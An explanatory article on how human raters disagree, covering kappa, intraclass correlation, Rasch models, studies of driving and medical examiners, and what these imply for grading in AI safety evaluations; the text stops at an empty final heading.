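# Examiner disagreement and human judgment in AI safety evaluations

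## How disagreement between examiners is measured

Examiner disagreement is the difference between qualified people's verdicts on the same performance. It affects any decision that rests on human judgment, such as who may drive alone, which medical student passes and which paper a journal prints. Organisations that test artificial intelligence (AI) for safety also rely on human judgment and face the same problem. A rater is anyone who judges, including examiners, reviewers, labellers and graders. A case is the performance or output being judged.

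Two raters may read the same conversation between a user and a chatbot and disagree about whether it is harmful or safe for several reasons. The rater who marks it harmful may be stricter and mark more conversations as harmful in general. The raters may value different things, with one looking for dangerous advice and the other for coldness towards a person in distress. One of them may have been inattentive and would have answered differently the next morning. Or the conversation may be a borderline case that almost anyone could judge either way. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and we can't tell which one is right from a single disagreement.

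### Where people judge in AI safety evaluation

One of the main forms of human judgment in AI safety work is the preference label, a person's record of which of two model outputs is better. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), developers usually use these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs as people would. They then use those scores to guide the training of the original model.

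Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its failures before others do. The red-teamer has to judge what to try, and then someone has to judge whether the response counts as a failure and how bad it is.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help someone cause severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review that the UK Government commissioned, recommends capability evaluations as a risk-management practice, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Some of these tests have an answer key. For the others, an expert reads the model's work and grades how much it would really help.

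### The parts of a score

Older test theory wrote a score as a true value plus one lump of error. Generalizability theory, a later branch of measurement statistics, breaks the lump up. *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed-effects models* gives the simplest version, a grand mean plus a person effect, a task effect and a residual. With raters added, it becomes:

score = overall mean + case + rater stringency + task difficulty + rater-by-case disagreement + residual

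- The overall mean is the average over all cases, raters and tasks.
- The case effect is how far this candidate or output really lies above or below that average. It is the part that the decision needs.
- Stringency is a rater's stable tendency to judge more strictly or more leniently than others.
- Task difficulty belongs to the route, the patient or the prompt, and it moves everyone's score.
- Rater-by-case disagreement is what remains between raters after stringency is gone, because they rank the same cases differently.
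- The residual holds everything else: a lapse of attention, a candidate's bad day, and any interaction that the equation leaves out.

The parts of a mark can cancel one another out, as in this invented driving test where the average mark is 6 out of 10. A candidate whose true ability is one point above average gets an examiner who is one point too strict and a route that lowers the mark by half a point. The examiner also dislikes this candidate's style of braking, which takes off another half point, and a quiet afternoon adds one point. The final mark is 6, so the candidate appears to be an average driver.

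Three of these parts have popular names, used in *Noise*, a 2021 book on unwanted variation in judgment by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. In the book's example, two judges each sentence the same ten offenders. The difference between their average sentences is level noise, or stringency. If they also rank the offenders in a different order of severity, that is pattern noise, or rater-by-case disagreement. Occasion noise is the change in one judge's verdict on the same case from one day to the next. In examining, occasion variation also includes day-to-day changes in the candidate's performance.

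The sources of disagreement a study can separate depend on which raters judged which cases. A study can detect differences in stringency if two raters have judged the same set of cases. To distinguish rater-by-case disagreement from a momentary lapse, it needs the same raters to judge the same cases twice. Few studies do this, and in the rest the residual combines several causes of disagreement.

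In *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) analysed 45,526 ratings in which Taiwanese supervisors recorded how much supervision a trainee ear, nose and throat surgeon needed. Real differences between trainees made up 26.9% of the variance, supervisors' stringency 10.8%, trainee-by-supervisor disagreement 10.4%, and the residual 40.1%. The rest was spread over tasks, settings and other interactions. Because no two supervisors independently rated the same encounter, the residual combines the effects of the patient, the trainee's form on the day and the supervisor's inconsistency in unknown proportions, so it can't be treated as a measure of examiner error alone.

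The proportions also vary by setting. For one pair of simulated emergencies, *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* estimated the stringency component at zero and found that the largest interaction was between physician and scenario. The physicians who did best in one emergency were often not those who did best in the other. Adding raters would not have solved this problem, though adding scenarios might have.

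In Jafari and colleagues' study, by contrast, every rater judged every case. Three psychiatrists scored 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages on eight criteria, using five-point scales. The most lenient averaged 4.19 and the strictest 3.64. The gap between them varied too much across criteria to be explained by strictness alone. It was below three-quarters of a point on six of the eight, but reached 1.69 on whether the response made its own limits clear. Interviews showed that the two applied this criterion differently. The strict psychiatrist gave high marks only to responses that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, whereas the lenient one was satisfied if the response did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Most of the gap on this criterion would remain after a statistical correction for strictness.

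Researchers disagree about whether pattern noise should be called noise at all. Sibony and Sunstein accept that it reflects people's values, but treat it as a liability wherever the public expects consistency. Jafari and colleagues answer that averaging away a principled difference leaves a standard that no expert holds. Their argument is strong for a criterion like this one, where the raters had no agreed standard, but weaker where a fact would settle the matter.

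### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater flagged at random but at their own rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

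In a hypothetical set of 1,000 transcripts where harm is rare, two raters each flag 20 transcripts, and their flags overlap on 10.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rater A passes | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Suppose two raters review the same 1,000 transcripts and each flags 20, but only 10 transcripts are flagged by both, so half of each rater's flags are not confirmed by the other. They still agree on 980 transcripts, or 98%. Chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.0192 / 0.0392, or about 0.49.

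The 98% comes almost entirely from transcripts that both raters passed. If rater B were replaced by someone who passed every transcript without reading it, that person would also agree with rater A on 980 transcripts, or 98%, but kappa would drop to 0. The statistician Bland makes the same point in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* with an observer who always answers "No" and still reaches 80% agreement with a colleague.

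Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) show in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* that percent agreement is an average of agreement on positives and agreement on negatives, weighted by how common each verdict is. In the example, positive agreement is 0.50 with a weight of 2%, and negative agreement is 0.99 with a weight of 98%. Overall agreement would still be 96% if the raters never flagged the same item.

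*Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays* (Pehrson, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern in real data. Six clinicians labelled 100 X-rays for findings outside the lungs, most of them uncommon in the set. Negative agreement was 0.97 and positive agreement was 0.25, yet the main coefficient reported was 0.87, which counts as "almost perfect" on a widely used scale. That coefficient was free-marginal kappa, which for a yes-or-no label assumes that raters would agree half the time by chance. It therefore equals twice the percent agreement minus one, and has the same weakness as percent agreement. For the two transcript raters, it would be 0.96.

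Cohen's kappa also has critics. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows that when examiners agree on 53 of 60 eyes (88%), kappa can be 0.18 or 0.77 depending only on how common the finding is. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* reports the complaint that raters may agree on most cases because they classify them correctly, and that kappa does not reflect this. Coefficients that model chance agreement differently can give higher values. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, one set of decisions with 91 to 94% agreement had kappas of 0.63 and 0.71, but values of 0.89 and 0.93 on Gwet's AC1.

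The complaint is much weaker for rare harms. When two raters flag at the same rate p, and each confirms a share s of the other's flags, kappa equals (s − p)/(1 − p), which approaches s as p shrinks. A low kappa on rare events therefore means that raters seldom confirm each other's flags, which is what a safety team wants to know. In the 0.18 example, the examiners agreed on the rarer verdict for one eye and disagreed on seven.

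Kappas are not directly comparable between samples with different mixes of cases. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators made yes-or-no checks on pairs and groups of AI safety examples, with about 90% agreement and kappas of 0.79 to 0.81. Their agreement was lower than the 98% above, but their kappas were much higher because their figures imply a chance agreement of only about one half. Bland warns that a sample in which rare cases are overrepresented yields a higher kappa than the population it came from. A kappa from a test set with added harmful prompts will therefore be higher than the same raters would get when screening ordinary traffic. The safest report gives the four counts, or at least positive agreement next to kappa.

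### The intraclass correlation

Scores on a scale need another index, since two raters who give 6 and 7 disagree less than two who give 2 and 9. The intraclass correlation (ICC) splits the variance of scores into a part from the cases, a part from the raters and a residual, as *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out. In its most common form:

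ICC = case variance / (case variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Reliability, in the strict sense, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the cases. Jafari and colleagues put it at 0.27 for a single psychiatrist over all criteria combined, so about 73% of the variation came from something other than differences between the responses.

An ordinary correlation can be perfect even when two examiners never give the same mark. Suppose one examiner gives four candidates 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 1, but with a pass mark of 3 the examiners disagree on whether the second candidate passes. The ICC above is 0.77 because it counts the difference in stringency as error. A "consistency" form, which does not, is 1. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists ten forms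 of the ICC, so "ICC = 0.8" is hard to interpret without knowing which form was used. A consistency form is enough for ranking candidates whom the same raters have all seen, but a fixed threshold requires absolute agreement. The choice can matter a good deal. For a trainee with ten observations, Chen and colleagues project a reliability of 0.77 for ranking and 0.65 for an absolute standard.

Published studies often use the wrong kind of index to measure agreement. In a 2019 review, *Reliability of Observational Assessment Methods for Outcome-based Assessment of Surgical Skill*, Groenier, Brummer and colleagues collected 491 reliability estimates from 247 documents. Correlations or Cronbach's alpha, which measure association, were used in place of agreement indices in 40% of the estimates for checklists, 50% of those for rating scales and 41% of those for other instruments. The studies tended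 to interpret the two kinds of index alike. For decisions that can end a surgeon's training, the reviewers ask for at least 0.90 on an index of agreement, and only 14% of estimates reached that level. Only 14 documents gave enough detail to pool, so their combined kappa of 0.78, though it looks respectable, describes a small minority of the studies.

### Averaging several raters

One unreliable rater can be part of a fairly reliable panel. If a single rater has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters:

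kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.4 and k = 3, the result is 0.67. The cases account for 0.4 of one rater's variance, and error accounts for the other 0.6. Averaging three raters leaves the case variance at 0.4 and cuts the error to a third, 0.2, so the cases account for 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67 of the total. Six raters would give 0.80, and reaching the 0.90 that Groenier and colleagues ask for would take fourteen.

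The formula for the reliability of averaged ratings holds only if the raters' errors are independent. Suppose one rater's reliability is 0.4, but 0.1 of that comes from a misreading that all the raters share, perhaps from the same training. The formula still gives 0.67 for the mean of three raters, but the share of variance that reflects real differences between cases is 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.50, and adding raters can't raise it above 0.75. Jafari and colleagues report that reliability rises from 0.269 for one psychiatrist to 0.525 for the mean of three, as the formula predicts. This match isn't evidence that the errors are independent, because both figures come from the same variance estimates.

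### Reliability and validity

A score is valid if it measures what the decision depends on. *Measuring what matters in healthcare* states that reliability statistics are not evidence of validity. Two experts who both mistake fluent but unworkable laboratory instructions for real help will agree with each other, but their grades will overstate the danger. They will also agree if both overlook the same subtle hazard, and their grades will then understate the danger.

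Kappa also doesn't measure how accurate the raters were on the 1,000 transcripts. They flagged 30 between them, ten of which both flagged. If all 30 are harmful, each rater missed at least ten harmful transcripts. If only the ten that both flagged are harmful, each rater raised ten false alarms. Some of the 970 that neither flagged may also be harmful. Kappa is 0.49 in all these cases, and only outside evidence about the transcripts can show which is true.

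## Driving tests: separating the examiner's error from the driver's

Driving tests are unusually well suited to studying examiner disagreement because the result is pass or fail, a second examiner can sit in the back seat, and the candidate can retake the test a few days later. Norwegian researchers who used a second examiner attributed inconsistent results to the examiners. British researchers instead had candidates take the test twice, and concluded that the inconsistency came from the candidates.

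### Two examiners in one car

The Norwegian Public Roads Administration wanted to know whether the driving test was harder in big cities than in small towns. In autumn 2002 it brought 90 learners and 12 examiners from Oslo, Fredrikstad, Mysen and Drøbak to a single route in and around the town of Moss. Bjørnskau (2003) analysed the results in *Stryk eller stå* ("Fail or pass").

One examiner sat in front and decided the official result, while another sat in the back and filled in the usual form. All twelve examiners worked in both seats, and each judged 15 candidates. Both examiners watched the same drive in the same traffic, so a disagreement between them could not come from the candidate driving better on one occasion than on another.

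The examiners disagreed on pass or fail in 25 of the 90 tests, or 28%. Chance alone would have produced 52% agreement, so the observed 72% gives a kappa of 0.42.

The two examiners also disagreed on fault scores. A candidate got one point for each minor fault, two for a larger one and five for a serious one, and lost a point for each mark of praise. The examiners' scores correlated at 0.62 and differed by 9.7 points on average, equivalent to about ten minor faults. One candidate got 38 points from the examiner in the front seat and 0 from the one in the back.

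Stable differences in strictness explain little of this disagreement. Examiners in the front seat passed 56 candidates, and those in the back seat passed 53. Individual examiners passed between 6 and 12 of their 15 candidates, but twelve equally strict examiners would show about the same spread just from being assigned different candidates. Fifteen candidates per examiner is too few to rule out moderate differences in strictness, but most of the disagreement seems to have been about particular drives.

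More experienced examiners tended to mark fewer faults. After Bjørnskau controlled for the candidate's age, lessons and background, each extra year of experience was associated with 0.38 fewer points, before any credit for praise. Yet experienced examiners did not pass significantly more people. An examiner's point count and pass rate can be only loosely related. Two examiners each passed 8 of 15 candidates, though one averaged about 30 points per candidate and the other about 17. Bjørnskau's explanation is that experienced examiners rely more on their overall judgment and less on ticking the form. That is plausible, but with only twelve examiners it is hard to separate experience from other differences. The Fredrikstad examiners were much more experienced than the rest, and the men had on average twice as much experience as the women.

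Bjørnskau also looked for what caused the differences between paired scores and found nothing statistically significant. Examiners from the same test station disagreed slightly less often than those from different stations (22% against 29%), but only 18 pairs came from the same station. Candidates did better with examiners of their own sex, but this effect was not significant either.

Bjørnskau concludes from the 28% that the examiner's characteristics, not the candidate's performance, decide more than one test in four. The figure is uncertain because it comes from 90 tests, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 38%. The sample was also not random, because driving schools chose whom to invite and learners could decline. However, the failure rates were close to those at the home stations that year.

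The wording of the claim is a bigger problem. Swapping the two examiners' seats would have changed the official result in 28% of the tests, but the candidate's driving still mattered in those tests, because it was presumably close enough to the borderline for two examiners to differ. If every drive deserves one correct verdict, exactly one examiner erred in each of the 25 splits. If examiners also err independently and all at the same rate e, they split in a share 2e(1 − e) of tests, and setting this equal to 25/90 gives e = 1/6. On these assumptions, about one official verdict in six was wrong, rather than one in four.

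We also can't attribute all of these errors to the examiners' characters or standards. Examiners would also disagree if one of them was briefly inattentive or had a worse view from the back seat. Because each examiner judged each drive only once, we can't separate these causes from lasting differences between examiners.

Swedish examiners seem to agree far more often than Norwegian ones. *Driving examiners' views on data-driven assessment of test candidates* (Driessen, Picco and colleagues, 2021) reports that Alger and Sundström (2013) also put two examiners in one car, and that the two reached the same verdict in 93% of tests. Alger and Sundström suggest this may be because Swedish examiners continuously discuss the quality of the test and the consistency of their marking. When the examiners disagreed, it was over how serious a fault was, how well the candidate had adjusted speed, and whether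 to penalise faults on single tasks or judge the drive more as a whole. Examiners disagreed in 7% of tests in Sweden and 28% in Norway, which suggests that the Norwegian rate is not a fixed limit on human judgment, though differences in the candidates may explain part of the gap.

### The same candidate on two days

In Britain a single bad moment can fail a candidate. DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking*, which the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency writes for its examiners, sorts mistakes by severity:

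- A dangerous fault involves actual danger to someone or to property.
- A serious fault is potentially dangerous or breaks the law.
- A driving fault falls short of safe and competent driving but would not fail the candidate by itself.
- Examiners do not record trivial deviations at all.

A candidate passes with no serious or dangerous faults and at most 15 driving faults.

The rule is simple to apply once the examiner has classified the faults, but classifying them takes judgment. In the guide's example, a candidate looks before pulling out of a junction but misjudges the distance of an approaching car, which has to slow down. This is a driving fault if the mistake did not compromise safety. If the candidate pulls out without looking effectively, it is a serious fault and the candidate fails the test. The classification depends largely on what the examiner thinks the candidate saw. An examiner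 may also treat a driving fault as serious if the candidate keeps repeating it, but the guide doesn't specify how many repetitions are needed.

Baughan and Sexton (2001), of Britain's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), asked in *Driving Tests* how often candidates would get the same result if they took this test again. They recruited 366 learners who had already booked a test and volunteered to take a second one within a few days. De Winter and Kovácsová (2016), in *How science informs engineering, education, and enforcement*, report that the study ran at 20 test centres in late 1998, that the second test was free and had a different examiner, and that a pass in either test earned the certificate. Neither the candidate nor the second examiner knew the first result until the second test was over.

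The table sets the results beside the Norwegian ones. "First" means the front seat in Norway and the first test in Britain.

| | Both pass | Only first passes | Only second passes | Both fail | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway: one drive, two examiners | 42 | 14 | 11 | 23 | 72% | 0.42 |
| Britain: two drives, two examiners | 80 | 57 | 75 | 154 | 64% | 0.25 |

Chance agreement is 52% in both rows, so the two kappas are easier to compare than most. Of the 137 British candidates who passed the first test, 57 (42%) failed the second. Only 37% passed the first time, but 58% passed at least one of the two tests, so a second attempt raised a candidate's chance of a licence even with only a few days to improve.

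Baughan and Sexton attribute most of the inconsistency to the candidates. They argue that many learners take the test as soon as their best driving would earn a pass, so a candidate may avoid a serious fault one day and commit one the next. They think differences between examiners are unlikely to matter much, because check tests with two examiners in the same car show "very high levels of agreement". They give no figures for these tests and do not say whether the second examiner reached a verdict independently.

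### How a perfectly judged test can still be unreliable

Baughan and Sexton support their argument with a simple model. They assume that a candidate has a steady underlying rate of failing faults, but that the number in any one test is a matter of chance and follows a Poisson distribution. If a candidate makes λ failing faults per test on average, the probability of making none, and so of passing, is:

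P(pass) = e^(−λ)

Take a candidate who averages one failing fault per test, and examiners who never make a mistake:

- The chance of passing one test is e^(−1) = 0.368, and the chance of failing is 0.632.
- The chance of passing both of two tests is 0.368² = 0.135.
- The chance of failing both is 0.632² = 0.400.
- The chance of the same result twice is 0.135 + 0.400 = 0.535, which Baughan and Sexton give as 53%.

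So two flawless examiners would disagree almost half the time about a driver whose ability had not changed. Agreement is higher for very good and very bad drivers, whose results are nearly certain. It is 83% for a candidate who averages 0.1 failing faults and 96% for one who averages four.

The model can reproduce the British result without any examiner error. Suppose half the candidates average 0.45 failing faults per test and the other half average 1.83. The better half pass 64% of the time and the weaker half 16%, for an overall pass rate of 40%, as in the study. If each candidate takes two tests and both are judged perfectly, the two results agree 54% of the time for the better half and 73% for the weaker half, or about 64% overall.

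Examiner error alone could explain the result equally well. If every candidate drove identically on both days and each examiner gave the wrong verdict 24% of the time, two tests would again agree in 64% of cases. We can't tell from a retest study which explanation is right, because both the drive and the examiner change between tests.

The missing check-test figure would help to settle it. Let q be the share of drives on which two examiners in one car would split, and d the share of candidates whose two drives deserved different verdicts. If examiners err independently of each other and of the drive, the share of candidates with two different results is:

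D = d(1 − q) + q(1 − d)

A candidate gets different results when the drives differed and the examiners' errors did not hide it, or when the drives were alike and an error made them look different. In the British study, D was 36%. The table shows the value of d this implies under different assumptions about q.

| If two British examiners would split over one drive in | then the drives deserved different verdicts for |
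|---|---|
| 0% of cases | 36% of candidates |
| 7%, as in Sweden | 34% |
| 28%, as in Norway | 19% |
| 36% | 0% |

If British examiners agreed as well as Swedish ones, Baughan and Sexton are right, and even perfect examiners would hardly have improved the result, but if they agreed only as well as Norwegian ones, much of the inconsistency came from the examiners. The phrase "very high levels of agreement" suggests the first case, but it is weak evidence for a conclusion that depends so heavily on it. Even a high value of d would not mean that the learner caused all the remaining inconsistency, because traffic, weather and route also change between two drives.

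Neither study put two examiners in the car on both days. With two examiners, disagreements over the same drive would have given q directly, and comparing the two days would then have given d.

De Winter and Kovácsová give a statistical reason why no driving test can score well on this measure. Very poor drivers mostly don't book a test, so the candidates are much alike and hard for any test to tell apart. The same examiners using the same form would look far more reliable if half the candidates were complete beginners. The situation is similar today. Ready to Pass, a government campaign for learners, reports that candidates failed 48% of tests in Great Britain in June 2026, so their results still tend to be uncertain beforehand.

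Baughan and Sexton think the driving test can serve its main purpose even if its results are close to random for borderline candidates. They see that purpose as making learners practise, since most people who fail train more and try again until they pass. For this, the test has to fail people who take it much too early. They still want it to be more reliable, so that it is more efficient and seems fairer to candidates.

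Their remedy is to observe more errors, either by making the test longer or by counting milder and more frequent faults. A longer test also needs a different pass mark. If the test were twice as long and one failing fault still meant failure, the candidate who averaged one fault would average two. Agreement would rise from 53% to 77%, but only because the candidate would fail 86% of the time. Counting milder faults is more promising. If those faults also followed a Poisson distribution, a candidate who averages ten driving faults would stay within a limit of 15 in about 95% of tests. The British authorities added such a limit in May 1999, after the retest study, but set it so high that fewer than 0.5% of candidates failed because of it, and a single serious fault still decided nearly every failure.

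### Re-grading an output and re-running a model

AI evaluators can likewise have two graders judge the same answer or have each judge a separate one. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer once and a harmful answer the next time. When two graders judge one saved answer, like two examiners in one car, any disagreement comes from the graders. Running the prompt again and giving the new answer to another grader is like the British retest, and a different verdict may come from the model, the grader or both.

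The Poisson problem applies to AI safety tests in almost the same way. If a model gives a harmful answer on 1% of prompts, independently each time, its chance of passing a 100-prompt test that allows no harmful answers is 0.99^100, or 37%. Two runs with perfect grading would produce the same verdict only 54% of the time. An evaluator who saw the verdict change might retrain the graders, but that wouldn't help because the grading was already perfect. More runs would help, and so would reporting the rate of harmful answers instead of pass or fail.

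The opposite mistake is to call an evaluation reliable because graders agree when they re-grade one set of saved answers. Their agreement shows that they judge those answers the same way, but not that the model would give similar answers if it were tested again.

Evaluators have an advantage over driving examiners because a transcript, unlike a drive, stays the same each time someone grades it. They can run each prompt several times, give each answer to two graders, and later give some answers to the same grader again without saying so. This lets them distinguish three sources of variation: differences between the model's answers, disagreement between graders, and each grader's own inconsistency.

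### Do test faults predict accidents?

Even a perfectly repeatable driving test would be of limited use if the faults it recorded had nothing to do with safety. Baughan and Sexton examined this with a postal survey of people who had passed about seven months earlier. They matched 29,559 replies to test records and compared the number of driving faults with the accidents drivers reported for their first six months after passing.

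For men there was no relation between faults and accidents. For women there was a weak one. But drivers with many faults also drove fewer miles, went out less at night and were slightly older, all of which could keep their accident numbers down. The researchers therefore fitted a model that allowed for these differences:

accidents = miles^b₁ × exp(b₂/age + b₃ × night driving + b₄ × faults)

The coefficient b₄ shows how expected accidents change with each additional fault when mileage, age and night driving are the same. It was positive and statistically significant, so more faults predicted more accidents. Whether the fault count is a valid measure therefore depends on the question. It gives some indication of how risky a person is at a given mileage, but very little indication of how many accidents that person will have.

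Baughan and Sexton see a case for failing people with many faults, since a new driver who now avoids busy or dark roads could stop doing so at any time. But they admit that mileage among new drivers reflects experience as well as exposure to risk, so someone who started to drive more might also become safer. Because everyone in the survey had passed, the data can't show whether people who failed for a serious fault would have had more accidents, which is the most important question for the pass rule.

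Better test performance does not reliably bring fewer crashes. De Winter and Kovácsová describe an American experiment that randomly assigned over 16,000 secondary-school students to an advanced driving course, a basic course or no course. Among those who later took a standardised road test, students from the advanced course drove correctly on 69% of the items and the control group on 62%, but the experiment gave no consistent evidence that the courses reduced crash risk. Smith, Christmas and colleagues note in *Equality in the driving test* (2025) that men in Britain pass the practical test more often than women, by around five percentage points, but have a higher risk of injury collisions when they start to drive.

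This may be partly because the test measures skill, while accidents also depend on how much risk a person chooses to take. VTI, Sweden's national road and transport research institute, had 70 learners drive in a simulator a few days before their real test (VTI, 2023). Many who failed the simulator screening because of risky behaviour passed the real test.

Examiners might notice such people even when the form doesn't capture the risk. A TRL report tentatively raised this possibility, and examiners and driving instructors in the Norwegian county of Rogaland believed they could spot dangerous drivers if they were free to use their own judgment. Brønnick, Boyesen and Bru (2005) tested this belief in *Farlig god sjåfør* ("Dangerously good driver"). Examiners and instructors rated the accident risk of learners who had just passed, and at least a year later the researchers asked the new drivers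 about their accidents. They received 378 usable replies.

Of these drivers, 124 had caused or helped to cause an accident or mishap without injuries. The examiners' ratings did not predict which ones. A statistical model based on the ratings identified only 4 of the 111 accident-involved drivers it could classify. The instructors did no better than chance, although they had spent far more time with the learners. Only about 39% of the original participants answered the follow-up, and the instructors had rated those who dropped out as slightly less safety-minded. Brønnick and colleagues think this difference is too small to explain the result.

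For accidents with injuries, the model using the examiners' ratings identified two of the three drivers involved and raised no false alarms, but a model with eight predictors can easily fit three cases. The ratings also contradicted each other, because the examiners placed these three drivers above average in risk on a seven-point scale but gave them below-average probabilities. Brønnick and colleagues suspect that a single examiner rated all three and read the probability scale backwards.

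## Clinical examinations: strict and lenient examiners

Bjørnskau could not tell whether some Norwegian driving examiners were stricter than others, because each had judged only 15 candidates. Far more data exist on British medical examiners. Doctors who seek membership of the Royal Colleges of Physicians take a clinical examination called PACES, in which two examiners watch them examine and talk to real and simulated patients. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) analysed the first nine sittings of PACES, in which 1,259 examiners gave 142,030 marks to 10,145 candidates. This total counts doctors once for each time they sat the examination.

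PACES consists of seven assessments. Two examiners mark each one from 1 (clear fail) to 4 (clear pass) without conferring. Some pairs judge two assessments, so a candidate gets 14 marks from ten examiners. The candidate needs a total of 41 out of 56 to pass.

As in the Norwegian driving study, both examiners judge the same performance. That study had 90 such double judgments, and PACES provided 71,015.

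### A model with a term for strictness

An examiner's average mark is a poor measure of stringency, since a low average may only mean weak candidates or difficult stations. McManus and colleagues separated these causes with a many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. The basic version deals with questions that have right and wrong answers:

log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty

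The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds. A value of 0 means even odds, and a value of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

PACES has four possible marks, so the model needs a threshold for each step up the scale: from clear fail to fail, from fail to pass, and from pass to clear pass. The last term is the examiner's stringency:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = ability − station difficulty − thresholdₖ − stringency

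Here Pₖ is the probability of mark k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the mark just below it. Because all the terms are on one scale, a stricter examiner has the same effect as a harder station. A computer program searches for the values that make the recorded marks most probable.

Take an invented candidate with an ability of 0.7 at a station with a difficulty of 0.1. The thresholds are −1.4, 0 and 1.3, which is close to what McManus and colleagues estimated. With a strict examiner, whose stringency is 0.4, the log-odds of a pass over a fail are 0.7 − 0.1 − 0 − 0.4 = 0.2, or odds of 1.2 to 1. With a lenient examiner at −0.4 they are 1.0, or odds of 2.7 to 1. The same calculation for the other steps gives the probability of each mark:

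| Examiner | Clear fail | Fail | Pass | Clear pass | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (−0.4) | 2% | 17% | 47% | 35% | 3.14 |
| Average (0) | 4% | 26% | 47% | 23% | 2.91 |
| Strict (+0.4) | 7% | 35% | 43% | 14% | 2.65 |

If all 14 marks came from average examiners at stations like this one, the candidate's expected total would be 40.7, almost exactly the pass mark. It would be 37 with strict examiners and 44 with lenient ones.

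### How many results depend on strictness

On the model's scale, the standard deviation was 0.87 for candidates, 0.33 for examiners and 0.10 for stations. Squaring these figures gives variances in roughly the proportions that McManus and colleagues report: 87% from candidates, 12% from examiners and 1% from stations. Stringency followed a normal distribution, so most examiners were somewhere between the extremes that medical examiners call "hawks" and "doves".

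These shares cover only main effects. The model has no term for rater-by-case disagreement, and the total excludes the residual. The 87% is therefore not the reliability of the examination, which the model estimates at 0.82, and McManus and colleagues warn that even this may be too high. We also can't compare the 12% directly with the 10.8% that Chen and colleagues found for surgical supervisors, because the 10.8% is a share of all the variance.

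McManus and colleagues then adjusted each candidate's total for the strictness of the examiners they happened to meet. The pass-or-fail result stayed the same for 95.9% of candidates. Another 2.6% had failed but would now pass, and 1.5% had passed but would now fail.

Differences in strictness partly average out over ten examiners. With the spread found in PACES, the chance assignment of examiners typically raises or lowers a borderline candidate's total by about one mark. That is enough to decide the result for someone who scores 40, though not for someone who scores 50. Many candidates score close to the pass mark, because the pass rate was 46.6%, which puts the pass mark near the middle of the scores, where candidates are most concentrated.

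Other kinds of luck affect a candidate's score more than the examiner's strictness does. Even after adjusting for strictness, the standard error for a candidate at the pass mark is about three marks, so someone who scores 41 may deserve anything from 35 to 47. We therefore can't treat the 4.1% of changed results as the share of wrong results. Some of the changes would be mistakes, and most wrong results near the pass mark probably have causes other than strictness.

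### Examiners who never judge the same case

A model can compare two examiners only if shared candidates link them, directly or through other examiners. If A has marked alongside B, B alongside C, and C alongside D, the model can put all four on one scale, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other. But suppose E, F, G and H work at another centre and mark only with one another. If we add 1 to the ability of every candidate at that centre and 1 to the stringency of every examiner there, the two changes cancel out and the model predicts the same marks. So we can't tell from the marks whether high marks at the second centre reflect good candidates or lenient examiners.

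This connection is called linkage, and in principle one examiner who travels between the centres can supply it. Linkage was fragile in PACES. Every combination of three sittings that McManus and colleagues tried had enough overlap, but the last two sittings alone split into 19 unconnected groups.

Medical students usually take an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which they rotate through a circuit of timed tasks with a different examiner at each. A large school runs several circuits at once, and each student meets only the examiners on one of them, so examiners on different circuits often have no students in common.

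Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, used shared videos to compare groups of examiners who had tested different students. At Keele University in England, 113 students took a 12-station OSCE before eight groups of examiners. The researchers filmed six of the students and chose four videos for each station. They asked examiners from every group to score the videos for their own station, and 73 of the 96 examiners did so. Because every group had now judged some of the same performances, the researchers could use a Rasch model to estimate how strict each group was and adjust every student's score, including those of students who were never filmed.

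For a student of the same ability, the strictest group of examiners would have given an average of 18.6 points out of 27 and the most lenient 20.5. The gap is 1.3 standard deviations of student ability. Adjusting for these differences between groups changed the scores of 39.8% of students by at least half a standard deviation.

The number of results that changed depended on the pass mark. Yeates and colleagues tried every pass mark from 16 to 19 points in steps of 0.1. At 16, where nobody failed on the original scores, the adjustment changed one result (0.9%). At 18.7, it changed 18 results (15.9%). The median across all the pass marks was six (5.3%).

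Graders of AI outputs can be disconnected in the same way. If two contractors grade separate batches of a model's answers and one reports twice as many harmful answers, its graders may be stricter or its batch may be worse. Giving both contractors some of the same transcripts would link the two sets of grades without any filming.

### Differences between sites and schools

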